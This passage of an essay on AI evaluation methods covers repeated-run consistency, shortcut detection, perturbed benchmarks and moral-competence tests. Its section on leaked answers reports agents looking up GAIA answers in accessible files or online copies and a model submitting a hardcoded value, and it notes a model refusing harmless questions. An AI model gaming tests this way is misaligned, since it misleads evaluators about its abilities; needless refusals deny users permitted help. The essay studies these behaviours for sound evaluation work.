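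The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed at least once, and only families whose original question at least three out of four people had solved. The questions are therefore not a sample of what people normally ask. On the remaining originals, people were right 90.8% of the time and usually needed about a minute. The five best models did better, with 96% to 98% of single tries right, but nobody tested whether people would be right every time.

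Each model answered every question six times. From these six runs, the researchers calculated the probability that four runs drawn at random would all be right. If c of the six answers were right, this is

(number of ways to choose 4 of the c right answers) / (number of ways to choose 4 of 6).

For a question with five right answers, it is 5/15, or one third. To get the score for a family, the researchers multiplied the results for its four questions, so a perfect family score requires 16 right answers out of 16. The five best models averaged 86% on this measure. Four of the 18 models show the range:

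| Model | One try right | At least one of four tries right | All four tries right | All 16 tries in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

### Slips and gaps

A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks an ability or because it slips, failing at something it can do. Slips should be scattered across runs and questions, whereas a missing ability should cause errors on the same questions every time.

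The best models' errors must cluster, because their scores fell only from 97% to 86% when the measure required 16 right answers. If a model had a 3% chance of error on each try, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time.

Errors cluster mainly on individual questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries, compared with the 91.5% (0.978⁴) expected if its errors were independent. It almost always solved about 98% of the questions and almost never solved the other 2%. GPT-6.2 Sol had nearly the same accuracy on single tries but was less consistent, solving slightly more questions at least once but fewer every time.

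The GAIA results show the same kind of clustering. If the agent with 79.2% accuracy had been equally likely to solve each task, its expected outcome consistency over five runs would have been about 0.47. It scored 0.84, so it must have solved most tasks either almost every time or almost never.

Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency for a model that failed one question in a family to fail the others too. The tendency should be strong if these repeated failures came from a missing general ability, such as being unable to count objects in pictures. If failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to have a family score of 77.4%, and its actual score was 80.5%. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six runs.

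Many failures are therefore too persistent to be random slips but too narrow to show that a whole ability is missing. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The 18 models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 runs and made only 11 errors on the other three combined.

A detail that makes some questions harder is a more likely explanation than an error in the reference answer, which would also make every model appear to fail. The researchers had checked this family by hand, and when another model reviewed the wrong answers from the whole exam, it judged only 3% of them possibly correct. In 16% of the failures the researchers examined, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping or drawn over, such as a key in a bunch. A model might be able to count separate keys but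 not overlapping ones. Whether it has a gap depends on whether we describe the ability as "counting keys" or "counting overlapping keys", which is the generality problem again.

Slips still matter, especially for weaker models. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family scores comes from questions that a model never solved, and the other half from questions that it solved only some of the time.

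Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail, it is rarely because they lack an ability. They base this on the 12 best models, which succeeded on at least one of 16 tries in 99.3% to 100% of families. This is weak evidence, because one success in 16 is a low standard. A system that guessed right a quarter of the time would meet it in 99% of families. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which got nearly a third of single tries wrong, met it in 98.8%.

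The experiment with reasoning effort is more informative because it removes a suspected obstacle and tests again. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 55.1% on families of mathematical and rule-following questions when it had little time to reason, and 97.5% when it had more. It evidently had the ability and had failed for lack of reasoning time. On questions about pictures, the same change raised its score only from 66.8% to 69.9%, so either the ability is missing or something other than reasoning time is limiting it. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers.

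Some failures are clearly not gaps. In 42 of the 132 mistakes in simple text procedures, the model worked out the right result and then wrote down a different one. Small models made nearly all of the 132 mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused to answer harmless questions in 1.6% of runs. These refusals were concentrated in a few families, so they looked like gaps. Counting the refusals and the few answers that ran out of space as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

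### How easily a right answer could have been wrong

These results can be used to check Pritchard's premise that generative AI could easily give a false answer. Dividing the share of questions a model gets right on all four tries by the share it gets right on a single try gives the probability that a right answer is followed by three more. This is over 99% for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 98% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and about 77% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

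The premise therefore fits the weakest model much better than the strongest, even on questions the researchers chose because models fail them. If we also count the variants as questions the user could easily have asked, GPT-6.2 Astra gets the rest of the family right about 94% of the time after one right answer. That figure is lower because the model has persistent trouble with particular questions, not because its answers change from run to run.

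A few runs can't rule out rare errors. A model that gets a question wrong once in 20 tries will still be right on all six of six runs about 74% of the time. Five successes out of five on a single task are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Averaging over many tasks gives a good estimate of how steady a system usually is, but showing that a particular answer is safe by Pritchard's standard for lottery tickets would take far more runs than anyone has tried. More runs also don't add tasks. Five runs of τ-bench produce 130 results but cover only 26 airline problems.

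### Steady success from leaked answers

Repetition measures variation, and a system can be steady for reasons that have nothing to do with skill. Princeton University's own tests contained an example. While checking the software that ran the agents on GAIA, the team found three ways in which an agent could get at the answers:

- The file describing each task also contained the correct answer. The software gave the agent only the question, but the agent could open the folder where the whole file was stored.
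- The names of the folders holding attachments included the name of the benchmark, so an agent could tell which test it was taking.
- Copies of GAIA were available online. The team found many cases in which an agent went straight to one of them to look up the answer.

An agent that finds the answer online will probably find it again on the next run, so its success looks like a steady ability to solve the problem. Rewording the question may not stop it from finding the same page. The team removed the answers from the files, hid the benchmark's name and blocked common websites that host copies. Like removing the demon from Sam's calculator, this takes away outside help and leaves the model unchanged.

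Logs of agents' actions can reveal such shortcuts even when the scores don't. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across a benchmark's data in a web search, opened the page and found the answer. In another case, DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a scientific paper's results and, when it couldn't process one of the files, submitted a value written directly into its code.

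If such a value happened to be right, an outcome metric would count it as a success, and five identical submissions would count as perfect consistency. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose a stricter standard that counts a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. This standard is closer to Sosa's idea of an apt success, but an examiner can't apply it by counting correct answers, no matter how many runs there are.

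## Experiments that change the question or the setting

Repeating a test leaves in place whatever may be helping the system. An examiner can learn more by identifying what besides skill could produce the right answers, changing the test so that it no longer does, and checking whether the system still succeeds. For example, if the examiner suspects that an agent looks up its answers online, they can disconnect it from the internet. If the agent still succeeds, it doesn't need the internet. If it fails, it may have been looking up answers, or it may have needed the internet for legitimate work such as checking a timetable. The examiner therefore also needs to check what else the change affected.

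### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans seemed able to add, read and tell the date. He answered by tapping a hoof, and he responded to other people as well as to his owner, Mr von Osten, which made a deliberate trick seem unlikely. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that explained how the horse did it.

Pfungst compared questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer the questioner didn't know:

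| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Finding a word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |

For the sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. They then repeated each sum with the total known. Pfungst alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse. Hans also got 4 of 14 calendar dates right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper, who did, was standing nearby.

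Hans evidently needed someone who knew the answer. To find out how the information reached him, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 tests in which he couldn't see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of tests, so discomfort couldn't explain the difference.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders shows how such a test can mislead. Hans kept straining to see past them, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had succeeded. He got 72% of those 39 right. Anyone who counted them as tests in which he couldn't see the questioner would have concluded that he was right more than half the time without seeing the questioner.

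Hans was responding to small movements by his questioners. They leaned forward slightly after asking, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they raised their heads a little without knowing it, and he stopped. Once Pfungst knew this, he could control the horse's answers by making the movements on purpose.

Von Osten had a different theory, that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question, and he had experiments to support it. Hans failed 19 times out of 20 when von Osten blocked the supposed sound, and was right 28 times out of 28 when he let it through. Pfungst repeated these experiments and got correct answers even with the sound blocked. Von Osten had changed the setting but was still part of it. He had expected Hans to fail with the sound blocked, and his own movements had presumably caused the failures.

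Hans was skilled at reading people's posture, but he couldn't do arithmetic. No number of new sums would have exposed this, because the questioner's head would have moved at the right moment for each one. Pfungst exposed it by changing what the questioner knew.

### Changing the wording or the answer

Most experiments on language models change the question instead of the setting. Suppose a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first 10 minutes and 50 cents a minute after that. A 60-minute call then costs $31. A same-answer test might ask about a 60-minute boat rental at the same rates, while a changed-answer test might ask about a 70-minute call, which costs $36.

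A system that has stored "$31" may recognise the reworded question and still get it right. That stored answer is wrong for the 70-minute call, but the system may give it again. Repeating $31 is much more informative than a wrong answer in general, since a slip in the arithmetic could produce any number. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines the two tests. It takes maths questions that a model can answer without writing out any reasoning, then changes only one number in one version and only the wording in another.

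Different sources of success predict different results:

| What produces the answers | Reworded question | Changed number |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stored under the exact wording | Fails | Fails |
| Answers stored under the gist of the question | Passes | Fails, often with the old answer |
| A general procedure | Passes | Passes |
| A weak system with a perfect solver attached | Passes | Passes |

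A shortcut could pass or fail either test, depending on whether the change happens to disturb it.

An examiner can also change the rules, in what researchers call a counterfactual task. In base nine, where each column counts in nines instead of tens, 14 × 13 is 183. A system that has memorised ordinary multiplication will answer 182, and so will the procedure machine, because its single-digit products and its rule for carrying are for base ten. Failing such a test therefore doesn't show that a system relies on stored answers, because it may have a real skill that covers only the usual rules.

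### The chest X-ray study

The Covid detector that Vandenburgh discusses comes from a real experiment. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported programs that could detect Covid in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a neural network in the same way and examined what it relied on to detect Covid. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to their department, the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

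The 408 Covid images came from a collection compiled from websites and figures in scientific papers. The 112,120 images without Covid came from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore also distinguished patients with Covid from those without it.

A program that never reported Covid would have been correct on about 99.6% of the images in this collection, so the team used a score called AUC instead of plain accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model rates a random Covid image as more likely to show Covid than a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

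The network did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, a loss of half would take a perfect model to 0.75. The team then trained a second network on the Spanish images, hoping that a single region would offer fewer shortcuts. This network also did well on images from its own sources and badly on the others.

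A drop in performance at new hospitals can have causes other than shortcuts. X-rays in scientific papers may show unusually clear signs of disease, while some of the Spanish patients had tested positive without any visible signs on their X-rays. So the team tried counting a Spanish image as Covid only if a radiologist had seen evidence of it, but the drop remained. Simpler models showed the same drop.

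The team also mapped which parts of each image influenced the network most, which included the lungs but also the image edges, the shoulders, and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. To check the maps, the team swapped the letters between a Covid image and one without. In one pair, this multiplied the predicted odds of Covid by about a million in the image without Covid and divided them by about 280 in the Covid image. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect. Swapping the letters was a same-answer test, since a printed letter has no bearing on whether the patient is ill.

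DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. The network used the patient's position, a cue that partly carried over from one dataset to the other. Networks can also detect a patient's sex from an X-ray, which would improve the scores at both hospitals if more men than women had Covid at each. The team concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of Covid.

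A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looks for shortcuts in the data itself. It uses "detectives", models that each respond to a single feature such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the Covid images from the rest, that feature is a possible shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets compiled by medical professionals. This method can find a shortcut before anyone trains a diagnostic model, but only in features that someone has thought to build a detective for.

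### Rewording 100 exam questions

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers have often used to compare language models. Its questions and answers are public, so models may have seen them in training. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested whether models depend on the original wording. They took 100 questions from six subjects and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two new versions of each. One was a paraphrase, and the other replaced names with descriptions. The right answers were supposed to stay the same. Six models, all of them now old, answered every version:

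| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |

GPT-4o did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases. This might mean that it doesn't depend on the original wording, or that it finds its own wording easier. But with about 100 questions, it may not mean anything. If the two scores came from separate samples of 100, the standard error of the difference would be

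√(0.588 × 0.412/100 + 0.677 × 0.323/100) ≈ 0.068.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −4 to +22 points. The result is compatible with both a small drop and a very large rise.

The two versions share the same underlying questions, which can make the comparison more precise, but this depends on how many answers changed. If nine of GPT-4o's answers changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If 20 changed to right and 11 to wrong, the net gain would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The percentage correct on each version isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

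GPT-4o's score also may not have risen. The six models average 66.0% on the original questions in the paper's results by subject, but 61.5% in its results by model. Both sets of results give 54.5% for the version with names replaced. The original scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini look inconsistent with the rest, because they match whole numbers of correct answers out of 102, while the other 16 scores match whole numbers out of 96. If the results by subject are correct and only these two scores are wrong, the two models averaged about 69% on the original questions, not the reported 56%, and GPT-4o's rise may be an error.

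The drops of more than 13 points for Qwen and Llama are better evidence, since they are slightly larger than chance would usually produce. However, they are the largest of several comparisons, and some of the paraphrases may have been unclear or changed the right answer. DeepSeek-R1's scores are barely above the 25% that guessing would give. It was a strong model for its time, so the test software probably misread its answers.

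### Leaked questions

Reddy M and Karmakar also looked for direct evidence that the exam had leaked. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and counted a question as leaked if the results contained a large part of its wording along with the correct answer. By this standard, 13.8% had leaked. They argue that the models' scores fell most in the subjects that had leaked most, but their evidence for this is weak. They checked only nine questions per subject. The science and mathematics category also had the highest leak rate, yet scores in mathematics fell by only about 5 points.

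They then hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the models to supply it. The models reproduced it word for word 14% of the time on average. An exact match suggests that the model had seen the question before, though some options are easy to guess, such as a missing number in a series. In another test, the models filled in a word missing from the question and were exactly right 47% of the time. This is much weaker evidence, because language models learn to predict missing words from their context.

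Reproducing a text doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do without having seen the whole list. They propose a stricter measure:

1. Train a model on data that includes the text, and measure its prediction error on the text, L₁.
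2. Train the same model without the text, and record the lowest error it reaches on the text, L₂.
3. If L₁ is below L₂, the model has memorised the text to the degree (L₂ − L₁)/L₂.

If a model's error on a text is 0.5 when trained with the text and 2.0 when trained without it, the degree of memorisation is 0.75. The measure requires control over training, so an outside examiner can't apply it to a commercial model. Ghosh and colleagues also found that models memorise some texts before they have learned the underlying language as well as they can. A model may therefore have memorised a leaked question and also be able to solve it.

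Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Memorization ≠ Understanding* that a model can memorize statements of a fact but fail to complete other sentences about it. They trained small open models on 500 invented facts, each worded in ten ways. One fact was that the film director Paxton had presented a new movie concept to the producer Helen and the actor Blake. The models could finish 76% to 87% of the training sentences exactly, but they gave exactly the right answer only 10% to 24% of the time when completing new sentences about the same facts, such as one ending "the director who presented … is". Practice with the new format raised this to 16% to 31%, so the unfamiliar format explains only part of the gap.

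### Changing the numbers

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems that researchers used widely to test reasoning. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, which made 5,000 questions. They also made versions with extra steps, and versions with an added clause that was supposed to be irrelevant. Four of their 25 models show the range of results:

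| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers hurt the models' performance more than changing the names. The researchers suggested that the models might have seen the original questions in training, and that they matched patterns instead of reasoning.

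The 5,000 questions with new names and numbers come from only 100 originals, so the drops in score are less certain than they would be with 5,000 unrelated questions. Gemma scored 87% on the originals, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, and its score dropped by 8 points on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* criticised this, and Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

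Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows each template its own difficulty. Only 8 showed a significant change. Chance alone would be expected to produce one, so the altered questions probably were harder for some of these models.

### Whether the added clause was irrelevant

The irrelevant clauses caused much larger drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

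*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) argues that the models were making a reasonable guess, since people don't usually mention that some kiwis are small unless it matters. The original clauses were not public, so the study had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 of the 945 questions. On all 945, the drop was almost the same as in the original study. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

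With 117 questions, the study could have missed a drop of a few points, but not a drop of 30 points. A more serious concern is that a language model chose which clauses to keep, so the filter may have kept the ones that are easiest to ignore. With a different model as the judge, the filter kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

Ambiguous wording doesn't explain every mistake in the original study. One problem was to work out how much Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. That was a plain error, though o1-preview is now two years old.

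### Results from 2026

*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested open models on altered maths problems in Bangla. The best scored above 85% on problems with new numbers, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.8% on reworded ones. But scores ranged from 6.6% to 31.8% on a change called "critical thinking". In the English benchmark GSM-Plus, this change removes a fact that the problem needs, so the right response is to say that the problem can't be solved. A model that scores high with new numbers and low here may be good at calculating but fail to check whether it has enough information.

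The newest models make few mistakes when a simple question is changed slightly, as GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the close variants in Humanity's First Exam showed. A model could not get those results just by storing answers to the original questions, though one that had also stored answers to the variants would pass. The exam's developers published the questions in November 2026, so examiners of later models will need new variants.

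### When the altered question is harder

A drop in score after a question is changed is evidence of stored answers only if the new question is as hard as the old one. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing a problem's numbers also changes its mathematical constraints. If the 60-minute phone call becomes an 8-minute call, only one of the two rates applies, and the problem loses a step.

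The questions in GSM-Symbolic contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured number size by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that multiplying a number by ten adds 1 to the total. After they accounted for number size, four of the eight significant changes were no longer significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection and shown that two of their models were nearly perfect at adding numbers of up to four digits. But a model may add 348 and 276 correctly when that is the whole question and still make a mistake in the middle of a longer problem.

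Długosz and colleagues also changed the worked examples before each question. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four new formats. In two of these formats, the model wrote a short program so that a computer did the arithmetic. The other two only reworded or reorganised the examples, so trouble with large numbers can't be the whole explanation.

Choosing only questions a model has already answered correctly can also create a drop in its score. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) describes a test that changes the numbers in problems a model has already solved. It uses only solved problems because a failure on the original gives no evidence about stored answers. But suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving any problem, old or new, on each attempt. Its score on the problems it has just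 solved is 100% by definition, and its expected score on the altered versions is 90%. The model appears to lose 10 points even though the change made no difference. The examiner can avoid this mistake by running the original problems again and comparing the score on the altered versions with that second score.

People also make more mistakes with longer numbers and unfamiliar rules. Most adults would be slow and unreliable at multiplying in base nine, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't multiply. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect a student who understood mathematics to vary so much in performance when only the names in the questions change. That is plausible, but they report no tests of students. An examiner who wants to compare models with people should give both the same original and altered questions. When the alteration is a new rule, it also helps to check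 first that the model understands the rule, for instance by asking it to count in base nine.

### Attached solvers and guards

A weak model with a solver attached can pass both same-answer and changed-answer tests. The two program-writing formats used by Długosz and colleagues are a mild example. The model's program specifies which numbers to combine and how, and the computer calculates the result. If the pair gets every altered problem right, that is evidence that the model can set up the calculation, but not that it can do the arithmetic. To test its arithmetic, the examiner has to remove the computer.

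A solver can only carry out the calculation it is given. Długosz and colleagues cite evidence that larger numbers also make models worse at setting up the calculation, and a solver can't correct those mistakes. A guard that knows the right answer, like the demon or Hans's questioner, hides many more of a system's mistakes.

To detect a guard, an examiner has to cut it off from the system or from the information it uses, as Pfungst did by choosing questions whose answers nobody knew. This is easy if the examiner knows the guard is there. Pfungst didn't know what was helping Hans, so he planned to exclude sight, hearing, smell and touch in turn. With an AI product, an outside examiner may not be able to cut anything off, because the company's service returns only the finished answer.

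## Experiments on moral judgment

An examiner who changes a question has to know whether the right answer changes too, which is easy for a question about a phone bill but often impossible for a moral one. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, so those problems have no answer key. Yet of the 69 evaluations they surveyed, 52 compared a language model's verdicts with reference answers, and only 10 assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

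A second difficulty is that developers train chatbots to give answers that people approve of, so a model may learn which verdicts win approval without weighing what matters in the case. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compares such a model to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The program would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics.

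### The facsimile problem

In *Nature* in February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a better way to test models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, they define moral performance as producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Like Sosa's apt success, this competence requires the answer to be right because of the ability. Some philosophers reserve "moral competence" for agents who also have motives, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models lack competence in that stronger sense, but Haas and colleagues' definition doesn't require it.

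They name three obstacles to testing for competence:

- **The facsimile problem.** A model may imitate moral reasoning without having it. Its training data contain the standard dilemmas along with years of commentary on them, so a thoughtful answer may be a reproduction.
- **Moral multidimensionality.** Many considerations interact, and their importance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.
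- **Pluralism.** Norms vary between cultures and areas of life. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

### One test in detail

Haas and colleagues call for adversarial tests, designed to make an imitation fail, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence. Adversarial questions should be new to the model, and the obvious guess should be wrong. One of their examples involves an artificial insemination that produces a very unusual family tree.

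*Moral evaluations*, Moore and Gottlieb's slides for a Stanford class that discussed the facsimile problem, presents a pair of cases along these lines. A man and his wife want a child, but the man is infertile. In one case, his father impregnates the wife through intercourse and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. In both cases, the child's grandfather is also its biological father. A model whose answers depend only on the family tree might condemn both cases as incest. A model whose answers depend on deceit and consent should treat them very differently, though it might still raise the question of what the couple will tell the child.

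This pair changes the method of conception and the secrecy together, so a model could pass by treating "licensed clinic" as a sign that all is well. Two more cases would separate these explanations:

| | The husband knows and agrees | The husband is deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic donation | Probably acceptable | Wrong, despite the clinic |
| Intercourse | People will disagree | Wrong |

A model that relies on the word "clinic" will approve of both cases in the top row, while one that responds to deceit will condemn both cases in the right-hand column. The bottom left case needs no agreed answer, because the other three are enough to tell these two models apart.

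Haas and colleagues recommend building a range of such substitutions into each question, some morally relevant and some not. They also want examiners to vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question when asked to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

### Whether competence is the best evidence

Haas and colleagues argue that proof of a model's moral competence would probably be the strongest evidence that it will keep giving acceptable answers when very many people use it. Reliability is hard to prove by sampling, which supports their argument. If reviewers approve all of 3,000 randomly chosen answers, the rate of bad answers is probably below 0.1%, by the rule of three, but a service that answers a million moral questions a day could still get 1,000 of them wrong. The estimate also stops applying when people ask different questions,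 many of which a competent model should still handle.

However, researchers can only infer competence from performance, using tests designed to rule out other explanations. The claim is most convincing as advice about which performance to measure, since a few hundred well-chosen variations may be more informative than thousands of familiar dilemmas. For a service whose questions never change, a large sample of its actual answers could be better evidence.

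A model may also understand what matters but fail to act on it. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Most of the experiments below test analytical competence, which is weaker evidence than practical competence of how an AI agent will behave.

### Ready-made cases and buried facts

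Kilov and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Each model read a short story and had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion, and name further information that would help.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. One was the well-known case of Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he can't afford. Such stories present the moral problem openly and may have been in the models' training data. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories, removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. In one of these, Ethan visits a household that wants to adopt a cat. The story mentions the weather, a passing train and Ethan's height. It never uses the word "neglect", but it describes three thin children in worn clothes who try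 to hug him, and a boss who tells him to keep quiet about what he saw.

For each experiment, 22 members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer to each story. In the second experiment they did the same with answers from 12 professional philosophers. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them. The table shows where the ratings of models and the public differed significantly:

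| Task | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Identify relevant features | GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek and Claude better | Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek worse |
| Weigh them | GPT-4o, o1 and Claude better | Claude and Gemini worse |
| Give reasons | GPT-4o better | No difference |
| Reach a conclusion | Llama better | No difference |
| Identify missing information | DeepSeek, Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini better | Gemini better |

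The differences were modest. The researchers converted the comparisons into scores with a formula in which the chance that an answer with score a beats one with score b is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The public's score was fixed at 0. At identifying features, GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the published stories, so it would beat the human answer about 58% of the time. Claude scored −0.35 on the new stories, so it would win about 41% of the time.

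Kilov and colleagues conclude that ready-made cases exaggerate models' abilities because the relevant details are already picked out. That is plausible, but their two experiments also differed in topic, familiarity and the human answers used for comparison, any of which might explain the drop. A cleaner test would present the same story with and without the irrelevant details.

The judges are another weak point. They didn't rate the philosophers above the public on any of the five tasks. Perhaps philosophers are no better at these tasks, or perhaps the judges couldn't recognise better reasoning. *A moral Turing test* reports that typing errors and length influenced whether people agreed with an answer. People also agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever wrote them.

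Most of the field has the same problem with ready-made cases. Of the 69 evaluations, Snoswell and colleagues found only one that made a model extract the relevant facts from a raw stream of information. They say the rest do "99% of the work" for the model. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

### What newer models do

The six models are now old, and later work has weakened the finding about buried facts. Lazar, who took part in the original study, now says its dataset was too small. His group has since generated 1,000 cases and presented each with and without distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript. The models picked out mostly the same features either way, though a very small model did badly when distractions were added. Lazar concludes that models "see right through the noise", but acknowledges that the test may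 be too easy to separate good models from better ones. The test also uses each model's answer to the clean case as the baseline, so it measures whether the model is consistent, not whether it chose the right features.

A model may also list the right features and still choose badly. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured choices instead of lists of features. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, they put short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the moral action by an average of 30 percentage points. Apart from GPT-4.1, they tested only small models, so their results may not apply to the best current ones.

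In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined *MoReBench* (2025), a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of what a good analysis should include. Leading models' essays had covered only about 60% to 75% of the points. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too, Claude Opus 4.6's covered 89% of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4's 88% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%.

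This is good evidence that the models can identify what kinds of things matter, but much weaker evidence that they can judge what matters most, because a model can cover many points in a long list without judging which are decisive. Llama 3.2 3B, the model that was easily swayed by unpleasant passages, covered 81%. Zhu and Lazar also had models rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that seemed too specific, and the average essay score rose from 71% to 89%. Some of those criteria were probably unfair, but more general criteria are also easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas and leave open whether the models judge for the right reasons.

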